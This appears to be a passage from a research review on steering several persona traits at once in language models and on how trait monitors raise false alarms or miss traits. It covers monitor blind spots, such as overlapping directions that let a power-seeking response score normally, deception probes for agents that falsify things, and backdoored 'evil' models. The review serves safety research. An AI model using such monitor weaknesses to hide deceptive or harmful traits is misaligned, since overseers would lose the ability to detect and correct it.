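MAT-Steer, a 2025 method by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, learns a vector for each attribute and a gate that sets how strongly the vector acts on each token. The gate is meant to keep the vector from acting on tokens that don't need it. Training also penalizes overlap between the vectors, which is meant to reduce conflicts between attributes. The method requires labeled positive and negative examples, and adding an attribute means training again.

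In K-Steering, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues replace the fixed vectors with a small neural network trained to recognize all the attributes from an activation. During generation, they calculate which small change to the activation would most increase the network's scores for the wanted attributes, and move the activation that way. The steering direction can therefore differ from token to token, which addresses the problem that a model's sensitivity to a push varies with the prompt and with earlier steering. However, the network is trained to recognize traits in activations, not to predict how a push will change the text.

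Ghasemi and colleagues tested MAT-Steer and K-Steering against ORBIT, and neither did well. MAT-Steer raised the average score for pairs of character traits in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.42 to 1.51, compared with 3.08 for ORBIT. In a separate test meant to make Llama-3-8B's answers more helpful, coherent and concise, MAT-Steer made them worse on all three counts. K-Steering left most scores for two or three traits close to their unsteered values.

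These results may reflect the settings more than the methods. In the test on Llama-3-8B, the researchers applied MAT-Steer at a layer that its developers had chosen for a different Llama model. For K-Steering, they searched for the strongest setting, between 1 and 32, that still gave coherent text. In Qwen, the chosen settings changed neither trait scores nor coherence for most combinations, which suggests the search stopped before steering had any effect. Like Ogasawara and colleagues' comparison with published MAT-Steer scores, this test was not neutral, and it didn't measure untargeted traits.

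### Staying close to ordinary activations

Adding several vectors can also push an activation into a region that the model never reaches on its own, where its text becomes incoherent. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, try to prevent this by removing the part of each vector that lies outside the range of normal activations. They steered models toward up to eight harmful traits at once, including downplaying distress and reinforcing paranoia, so that the models would respond badly to people in a mental-health crisis. Their aim was to study such conversations and test protective system prompts.

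They extracted the vectors with the persona-vector method and recorded the model's activations on 500 varied prompts. From these they computed the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 4 to 256. If the rows of a matrix $B$ hold those directions, the projected steering vector is

$$v' = B^{\top}B\,v$$

They then added each projected vector at the layer where its trait responded best. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the trait score averaged over the harmful traits.

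| Vectors | Coefficient | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.2 | 90.2 |
| Unprojected | 1 | 42.5 | 4.8 |
| Unprojected | 1.5 | 15.4 | 0.1 |
| Projected, 64 directions | 1 | 18.8 | 89.2 |
| Projected, 256 directions | 1 | 31.0 | 83.5 |
| Projected, 128 directions | 1.5 | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| Projected, 256 directions | 1.5 | 48.7 | 58.2 |

At a coefficient of 1, the unprojected vectors produced near-gibberish, while projected vectors reached a similar trait score at 1.5 with mostly coherent text. But projection shortens a vector, and Chia and colleagues did not restore the original length, so some of the improvement may come from weaker steering. They did not test unprojected vectors at coefficients between 0 and 1, where those vectors might reach the same trait score with much better coherence. Small differences in the table also mean little, because further runs with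 a coefficient of 0 gave trait scores of around 11 instead of 15.

The method protects fluency but doesn't separate the traits from one another. Projecting onto a small subspace may even increase the overlap, since eight vectors confined to four dimensions can't all be perpendicular. The traits also responded very unevenly. In Qwen3-14B, the most coherent selected setting raised "romanticizing loss and attachment" from 8.3 to 86.3 but "inadequate crisis response" only from 0 to 3.7. The second trait consists largely of dismissive refusals to help, which are hard to combine with the excessive emotional validation that another vector promoted.

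Chia and colleagues checked one behavior they were not steering. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the share that produced unsafe answers fell from 5.4 per cent to below 1 per cent in Llama and stayed below 1.5 per cent in two Qwen models. These rates fit their claim that the vectors changed specific behavior without a general loss of safety. There is no matching result for unprojected vectors, so it is unclear whether projection was responsible.

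Izawa and colleagues address the same loss of coherence by steering only a few attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block whose outputs add up before they enter the residual stream. They extracted persona vectors from each head's output and measured how much each head contributed to the total. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in a single layer contributed far more than the rest. The researchers report that steering only these heads keeps the text more coherent than steering the residual stream.

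The method needs only the usual contrasting prompts. In the study, the same three attention heads stood out for all six traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering at these heads may avoid affecting unrelated information such as facts and grammar, but the trait directions can still overlap there because every trait is steered through the same heads. The study's two main ratings cover the steered trait and coherence, and don't measure whether steering one trait changes another.

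### Extracting one direction for the combination

These methods start from a separate direction for each trait, except K-Steering, which trains one network for all traits. A researcher can also extract a single direction for a combination of traits. This avoids assuming that the sum of two trait vectors represents both traits together. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* does this for eight mental tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking (checking ideas for logical consistency) and extraverted intuition (exploring new possibilities).

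The method needs examples with a score for every trait. The researchers had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, then had each studied model play the characters and fill in a questionnaire covering the eight functions. To extract a joint direction, they added each character's scores on the two target functions and took the usual difference in average activations between the ten characters with the highest totals and the ten with the lowest.

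They then measured how much of each joint direction a weighted sum of the two single-function directions could reproduce. For a joint direction $u_{12}$ of length one, they chose the weights that minimize the length of the remainder:

$$r = u_{12} - w_1 u_1 - w_2 u_2$$

The average length of the remainder over twelve pairs was 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. The averages were about twice as large for mismatched pairs of functions.

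A remainder of 0.38 means that the best weighted sum still has a cosine of about 0.92 with the joint direction, though the paper calls the remainders substantial and concludes that single directions miss part of the joint target. Nghiem and colleagues' directions for a single trait changed about as much when they varied only the prompts. With only ten characters at each end, much of the remainder could be estimation error. Extracting a single function twice, from different characters, would show how large that error is.

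Pairing extraverted intuition with introverted sensing, which favors the familiar, left the largest remainder in every model (0.65 in Llama). If these functions are close to opposites, their contributions to the total largely cancel, so incidental differences between the selected characters would make up more of the joint direction.

Adding the scores also doesn't guarantee that the selected characters have both tendencies. A character with scores of 100 and 60 ranks equally with one who scores 80 on both, and the function whose scores vary more has more influence on the ranking. This may be why Llama's joint direction for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition is mostly a direction for introverted thinking (the fitted weights are 0.93 and 0.25, respectively).

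That pair is also the only one the researchers steered jointly. A single vector moved both questionnaire scores in Llama, but the unsteered model already scored 88 and 86 out of 100, which left more room to lower the scores than to raise them. The steered model filled in the questionnaire about itself, so the scores don't show how it would behave in conversation. The main results for the joint vector cover only the two target functions.

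The approach would suit a target such as warmth without sycophancy, because a researcher could rank responses by their warmth score minus their sycophancy score. It would still need enough responses that are clearly warm and not sycophantic, which were scarce in Ogasawara and colleagues' data. Each combination also needs its own direction, so 19 traits would require 171 directions for pairs alone. To judge whether that effort is worthwhile, researchers would need to steer with the joint direction and with its best weighted sum at the same length, then score all the traits in the resulting text. The study leaves this comparison for later.

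## When a monitor for one trait reacts to another

The side effects of steering are hard to predict because later layers transform whatever a researcher adds. Monitoring avoids this difficulty because a monitor only reads the activation at one layer. If two trait directions overlap, the reading for one trait includes a share of the other, and the cosine between the directions gives the size of that share. Researchers can therefore use the cosine to estimate how often a monitor will raise a false alarm, meaning its reading exceeds the threshold when its trait is absent. They have hardly checked such estimates on persona vectors, and the best measurements come from monitors for other concepts.

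### False alarms and hidden traits

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are trait directions of length one with cosine $r$, and write an activation as

$$h = s_a\,a + s_b\,b + e$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the strengths of the two traits compared with ordinary responses, and $e$ is everything else that varies, such as topic and grammar. The projection onto $b$ is then

$$p_b = h \cdot b = s_b + r\,s_a + \varepsilon_b$$

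where $\varepsilon_b = e \cdot b$ acts as noise.

In an invented example, the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. When neither trait is present, the reading exceeds the threshold in 2.3 per cent of responses. If $a$ is present at a strength of 3, $b$ is absent, and the cosine is 0.5, the average reading for $b$ rises to 1.5. The reading then exceeds the threshold whenever the noise is above 0.5, which happens in 31 per cent of responses. If $a$ is warmth and $b$ is sycophancy, almost a third of these warm but honest responses would set off the sycophancy monitor.

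A cosine of 0.5 is realistic. The overlap between nervousness and carelessness in *PERSONA* is larger and would give 42 per cent false alarms in the same example.

If the cosine is negative, the other trait lowers the reading, so the monitor can miss a trait that is present. When $b$ has a strength of 3 and $a$ is absent, the monitor for $b$ detects it in 84 per cent of responses. Adding $a$ at a strength of 3, with a cosine of −0.5, lowers the average reading from 3 to 1.5 and the detection rate to 31 per cent.

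Missing a trait may be a more serious safety problem than raising a false alarm, which at least gives someone a response to inspect. The directions for traits such as helpfulness mostly point away from those for traits such as power-seeking, so a response that is both unusually helpful and power-seeking could get a normal score from a power-seeking monitor.

### What it costs to correct the readings

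Replacing projections with trait coordinates removes the contribution of the other trait. For two traits, the corrected reading is

$$z_b = \frac{p_b - r\,p_a}{1 - r^2} = s_b + \frac{\varepsilon_b - r\,\varepsilon_a}{1 - r^2}$$

The strength $s_a$ has dropped out, so warmth no longer raises the sycophancy reading. The noise, however, has grown. If it is equally large in every direction, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$, and the variance of the corrected noise is

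$$\frac{1 - 2r^2 + r^2}{(1 - r^2)^2} = \frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

At a cosine of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.15, so the threshold must rise from 2 to 2.31 to keep false alarms at 2.3 per cent. The monitor then detects a trait at a strength of 3 in 73 per cent of responses instead of 84 per cent. At a cosine of 0.87, the highest that Ogasawara and colleagues tested, detection falls to 30 per cent.

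A cruder remedy is to keep the readings unchanged and raise the threshold until the other trait causes no extra alarms. The table compares the two remedies in the same example. The second column gives the false alarms without either remedy when the other trait is at 3. The last two columns give the detection rate for the monitored trait when it is at 3 and the other trait is absent.

| Cosine | False alarms without a remedy | Detection with a higher threshold | Detection with corrected readings |
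|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 54% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 14% | 56% |
| 0.87 | 73% | 5% | 30% |

Correcting the readings works much better than raising the threshold, and it also helps when one trait hides another. The noise depends only on $r^2$, so it is the same for positive and negative cosines. At a cosine of −0.5, the correction raises detection from 31 back to 73 per cent when both traits are present.

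The correction is not always worthwhile, though. If the other trait appears in 1 per cent of responses, a cosine of 0.5 raises the overall false-alarm rate only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, and removing that increase would lower the detection rate by 11 or 12 percentage points. If the other trait appears in 20 per cent of responses, the overall false-alarm rate is 8 per cent, and the correction looks more worthwhile. A trait that is equally strong in every response needs no correction, because the threshold already accounts for it.

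The loss of detection from this correction also grows with the number of traits. With seven directions whose pairwise cosines are all 0.5, correcting for the other six lowers detection to 61 per cent. These figures assume equal noise in every direction. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, so the actual loss has to be measured.

### Traits that are not on the list

Correcting for a trait requires its direction. If an activation contains an unlisted trait $c$ at strength $s_c$, the corrected reading for $b$ shifts by

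$$\frac{r_{bc} - r\,r_{ac}}{1 - r^2}\;s_c$$

where $r_{ac}$ and $r_{bc}$ are the cosines of $c$ with $a$ and $b$.

The correction can even introduce a new error. Suppose that warmth and sycophancy have a cosine of 0.5, and that enthusiasm, an unlisted trait, has a cosine of 0.5 with warmth and 0 with sycophancy. Enthusiasm doesn't affect the original sycophancy reading, but it raises the warmth reading, and the correction subtracts part of that increase from the sycophancy reading. With enthusiasm at a strength of 3, the corrected monitor detects sycophancy at a strength of 3 in only 39 per cent of responses, compared with 73 per cent when enthusiasm is absent.

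If enthusiasm overlaps with sycophancy instead of warmth, the correction raises the rate of false alarms caused by enthusiasm from 31 to 39 per cent. Adding enthusiasm to the list would fix both errors but increase noise, and a researcher would first have to think of including it.

### Many monitors and rare traits

Running more monitors produces more false alarms, even if the directions are perpendicular. If eight independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, at least one goes off in 17 per cent of ordinary responses. With 20 monitors, the figure is 37 per cent. To bring the combined rate for eight monitors back to 2.3 per cent, each threshold has to rise from 2 to about 2.76 standard deviations, which lowers detection of a trait at 3 standard deviations from 84 to about 60 per cent.

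When trait directions overlap, one trait can set off several monitors at once. If sycophancy is at 3 and its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each of seven others, it causes an average of 2.2 false alarms in addition to the sycophancy alarm. Several alarms on one response are therefore weak evidence that several traits are present.

Most alarms will also be false if the trait is rare. If one response in 1,000 shows the trait at a strength of 3, and a monitor has 84 per cent detection and 2.3 per cent false alarms, about one in 28 alarms is correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate can sharply reduce detection. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe, a linear classifier applied to activations, that detects whether an AI agent has falsified something. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one 97.9 per cent of the time. With the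 threshold set for 2 per cent false alarms on neutral turns, it detected 56.8 per cent of the positive cases, but at 1 per cent it detected only 18.9 per cent.

Normally distributed readings with the same AUROC would give detection rates of about 79 and 71 per cent. The comparison is rough because the study set its thresholds on single turns but counted detections over whole trajectories. Still, it suggests that the examples above, which assume normal distributions, may overstate detection rates at strict thresholds.

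### Measured cross-reactions in other monitors

No published study seems to report how often persona-vector monitors raise false alarms for one another's traits. The closest measurements are in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), which tested whether probes for one attribute of a text react to another. In one test, the probes detected whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. Klein used human-written edits that changed only the opinion of the food, and measured how far the service score moved as a share of the score gap between reviews with good and bad service.

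The opinions of food and service matched in 90 per cent of the training reviews. Among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B and by 25 to 63 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by 1 to 6 per cent across the main tests.

Part of the reaction came from the training data. In product reviews, first-person writing is almost unrelated to whether the review is negative. But when Klein chose training examples in which the two were correlated, the sentiment probes also learned to respond to first-person wording. Contrast prompts can mix warmth into a sycophancy direction in the same way.

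Balanced training data removed most of the consistent shift, but some remained for food and service. The directions for those two attributes had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. This geometry predicted how strongly the simplest probes reacted to food, with an average error of 11 per cent of the gap. Those probes subtract one class average from another, as the persona-vector method does. This result is the best available evidence that the formula for false alarms roughly holds in real models.

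A probe's accuracy did not show how strongly it reacted to a second attribute. Across Klein's tests, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. In a simulation with balanced training data, increasing the overlap between two directions greatly increased the cross-reaction but changed the standard probes' AUROC by at most 0.03. A sycophancy direction that perfectly separates sycophantic answers from honest ones could therefore react strongly to warmth.

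Removing the second attribute's direction before training made probes react less to that attribute. For a Qwen probe that distinguishes biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, changing the person's gender moved the score by 22 per cent of the gap between the two professions. After the removal, the shift was 7 per cent, with equivalent accuracy. Klein also recommends choosing probes by their accuracy on cases where the two attributes disagree. For warmth and sycophancy, these would be warm answers that are honest and cold answers that are sycophantic. The edits are imperfect because language models wrote many of them and filtered them all, and only 86 edits of food opinions passed the filter. Klein measured shifts in scores, not false-alarm rates.

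A monitor for one trait doesn't always react to others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained probes on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found that they were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on all the others. Closely related behaviors seem to be harder to separate. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception and tested each on examples of every type. For eight of the types, at least three probes meant for something else did better than the type's own probe. That is harmless if the goal is to catch any deception, but an alarm from one of these probes is weak evidence about which kind is present.

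### Screening training data with eight directions

Researchers can also use projections to screen training data before fine-tuning a model on it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tried this on data with false statements but nothing openly harmful. They had found that teaching a model something false can make it give harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions, especially if it still represents the truth internally.

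For each fact, the researchers built two datasets with the same false claim, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union in 2016. For the "instructed" dataset, they told a model to answer as if the claim were true and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" dataset, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The instructed dataset caused more misalignment than the immersive one on 11 of 12 facts.

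They then checked whether they could have used persona vectors to identify the more damaging version in advance. For seven of the facts, they ran the original Qwen3.6-27B over answers to 70 shared questions and projected its activations onto eight directions: evil, callousness, manipulativeness, machiavellianism, dishonesty, overconfidence, hallucination and sycophancy. Each direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples of its own trait.

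Both false datasets had higher readings for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matched true answers, so the projections detected that the data was false. The next table compares the two false datasets with each other and counts the facts for which the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Direction | Higher reading | Facts with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
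| Sycophancy | Instructed | 7 of 7 |
| Dishonesty | Instructed | 4 of 7 |
| Manipulativeness | Instructed | 3 of 7 |
| Evil | Immersive | 3 of 7 |
| Callousness | Immersive | 3 of 7 |

The readings for overconfidence, machiavellianism and hallucination barely differed. Anyone who screened only for the evil trait would have found nothing for some facts and suspected the less damaging dataset for others.

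Only the sycophancy direction separated the datasets on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Of the 56 comparisons between eight directions and seven facts, one or two would favor the instructed dataset by luck, but lucky differences would not all fall on the same trait. The paper's main text describes the two datasets as similar on every trait, which understates this result.

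The high sycophancy reading is still the hardest of the eight to interpret as a warning. The instructions behind the more damaging dataset told the model to assert a claim and never qualify it, which is already a compliant way of answering. The sycophancy direction may have picked up that compliance, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate it from whatever causes the misalignment. They wouldn't expect the same signal from data written another way. The reading might also lead an engineer to look for flattery in the data, which is not the problem.

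Overlap between the directions could also contribute. The sycophancy and confidence directions overlapped in most of Nghiem and colleagues' models, so unqualified assertions might raise the readings for both. But the overconfidence readings hardly differed, which makes overlap with confidence a less likely explanation. Converting the average projections into trait coordinates would test for overlap among all eight traits. The noise added by the conversion would matter less here, because averaging over 70 answers reduces it by a factor of about eight if the answers vary independently.

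A related experiment in the same paper shows that the dishonesty reading also depends heavily on topic. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made 20 datasets of wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness, and measured the dishonesty reading for each in Qwen2.5-7B. Within each subject, the reading generally rose as the answers became more wrong, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But the subjects started from different baselines, and even the most wrong sports answers stayed below the average for all 20 datasets. Across all 20, the reading had a correlation of only 0.05 with the misalignment that the data caused. Topic acts here like an extra trait that isn't being monitored, and no single threshold works for every subject. Subtracting the reading for correct answers on the same topic, as the researchers did for the single facts, removes much of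 this effect, but it requires a matched set of correct answers.

### When the model takes on another character

Monitors usually rely on trait directions taken from the default assistant, but users often ask models to adopt other personas. Because trait directions change with the persona, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* warns that monitors may get worse as the model moves away from the assistant, which is where people need them most. The published abstract gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much worse they get.

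A new persona can change both the direction that best represents $b$ and its cosine with $a$. A correction based on the assistant's cosines would then subtract the wrong amount. For example, if the true cosine is 0.7 but the correction uses 0.5, a warmth of 3 would still raise the corrected sycophancy reading by 0.8.

A direction can also keep tracking the same trait while the tasks that activate it change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers, even as prompts and situations change those preferences. *Where is the Mind?* describes such a direction as strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email in the default assistant, but strongly active for phishing under an evil persona. A high reading means that the current character likes the task, so it is not a reliable sign that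 the request is harmless.

A monitor may also react to the user's traits instead of the model's. *Where is the Mind?* measured Qwen 3 32B's projections onto the assistant axis during a conversation that gradually drew the model out of its assistant role. Holding the model near the assistant persona while it wrote its replies hardly changed the readings on the user's messages. The paper suggests that the model uses the same direction to represent the user during those messages. Although the experiment covered only one conversation, it is a reason to monitor only the tokens the model writes. Otherwise, a rude or manipulative user might trigger the monitor.

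Role-play also makes it harder to decide what counts as a false alarm. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two deception probes on harmless answers, such as sarcastic remarks, a game of giving only wrong answers, and a medieval farmer's beliefs about the human eye. It labeled all of these honest because the model wasn't trying to fool anyone, and argues that apparent evidence of deception often comes from surface features of the text.

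*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the opposite label, counting a statement as false if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the statement fits the role. By that standard, many earlier probes missed falsehoods that models told in character, and every earlier probe failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. An alarm on the farmer's answer would therefore be a false alarm in one study and a correct detection in the other. Developers of trait monitors must likewise decide whether a villain's lines in a story should set off the "evil" monitor.

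### The "evil" reading when a model refuses

A monitor for evil is of little use if it reacts whenever a user mentions something harmful. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that such a monitor doesn't do this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on malicious answers to health questions, which made it more likely to help with harmful requests when the prompt matched its evil character. They then extracted an evil direction with the persona-vector method and projected the model's average response activations onto it.

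The projection was much higher than usual when character-matching prompts succeeded in getting harmful help, but it stayed near its baseline when users asked directly for something malicious and the model did not comply. A second model, trained to be evil only after a trigger phrase, showed the same contrast. Its projection also rose steadily with the judge's score for how evil the responses were.

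The reading therefore doesn't seem to react to a harmful topic alone. But one group of responses contains harmful help in a villain's voice, while the failed requests in the other group have neither the help nor the voice. A high projection could therefore come from the malice, the dramatic style or compliance with a harmful request. Testing harmless villain dialogue and harmful instructions in a neutral tone would help separate these explanations. Su and colleagues describe the evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

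They also had most of the material for a test across traits. Besides the evil models, they trained sycophantic and hallucinating ones. With Qwen2.5-14B, character-matching prompts got harmful help from these in 45 and 81 per cent of attempts, respectively. Projecting these responses onto the evil direction would show whether the monitor reacts to evil in particular or to any character that gives harmful help. Ordinary, harmless responses from the sycophantic model would test for false alarms more cleanly.

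### How to measure false alarms between traits

For every ordered pair of traits, a direct test would need responses that clearly show the first trait and clearly lack the second. Klein's method suggests how to make them. For each neutral answer, a writer or a language model would produce a version that adds only warmth, another that adds only sycophancy, and a control version that replaces a few words with synonyms. Researchers would set each monitor's threshold so that 2 per cent of a separate collection of neutral answers set it off, and then count how many of the warm answers set off the sycophancy monitor.

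Eight traits form 56 ordered pairs. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 31 per cent to within 5 percentage points would take about 330 responses per pair, or some 18,500 in total, which is feasible for a small model. We could use the same responses to measure how much trait coordinates reduce the false alarms. We could also use responses with both traits present to measure how often one hides the other, and repeat the test under several personas to check whether the thresholds still hold outside the default assistant.

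Checking that a trait is really absent would be the difficult part. If the judge rates all warm answers as somewhat sycophantic, it will discard the warm but non-sycophantic answers needed for the test, and the false-alarm rate will look too low. People would therefore have to label at least some of the responses. For warmth and sycophancy, some of the material may already exist in Ogasawara and colleagues' 503 sets of answers, which range from very cold to very warm without endorsing the user's belief. Comparing how often a sycophancy monitor flags the very warm versions with how often it flags the neutral ones would give a first measured false-alarm rate for one trait against another.
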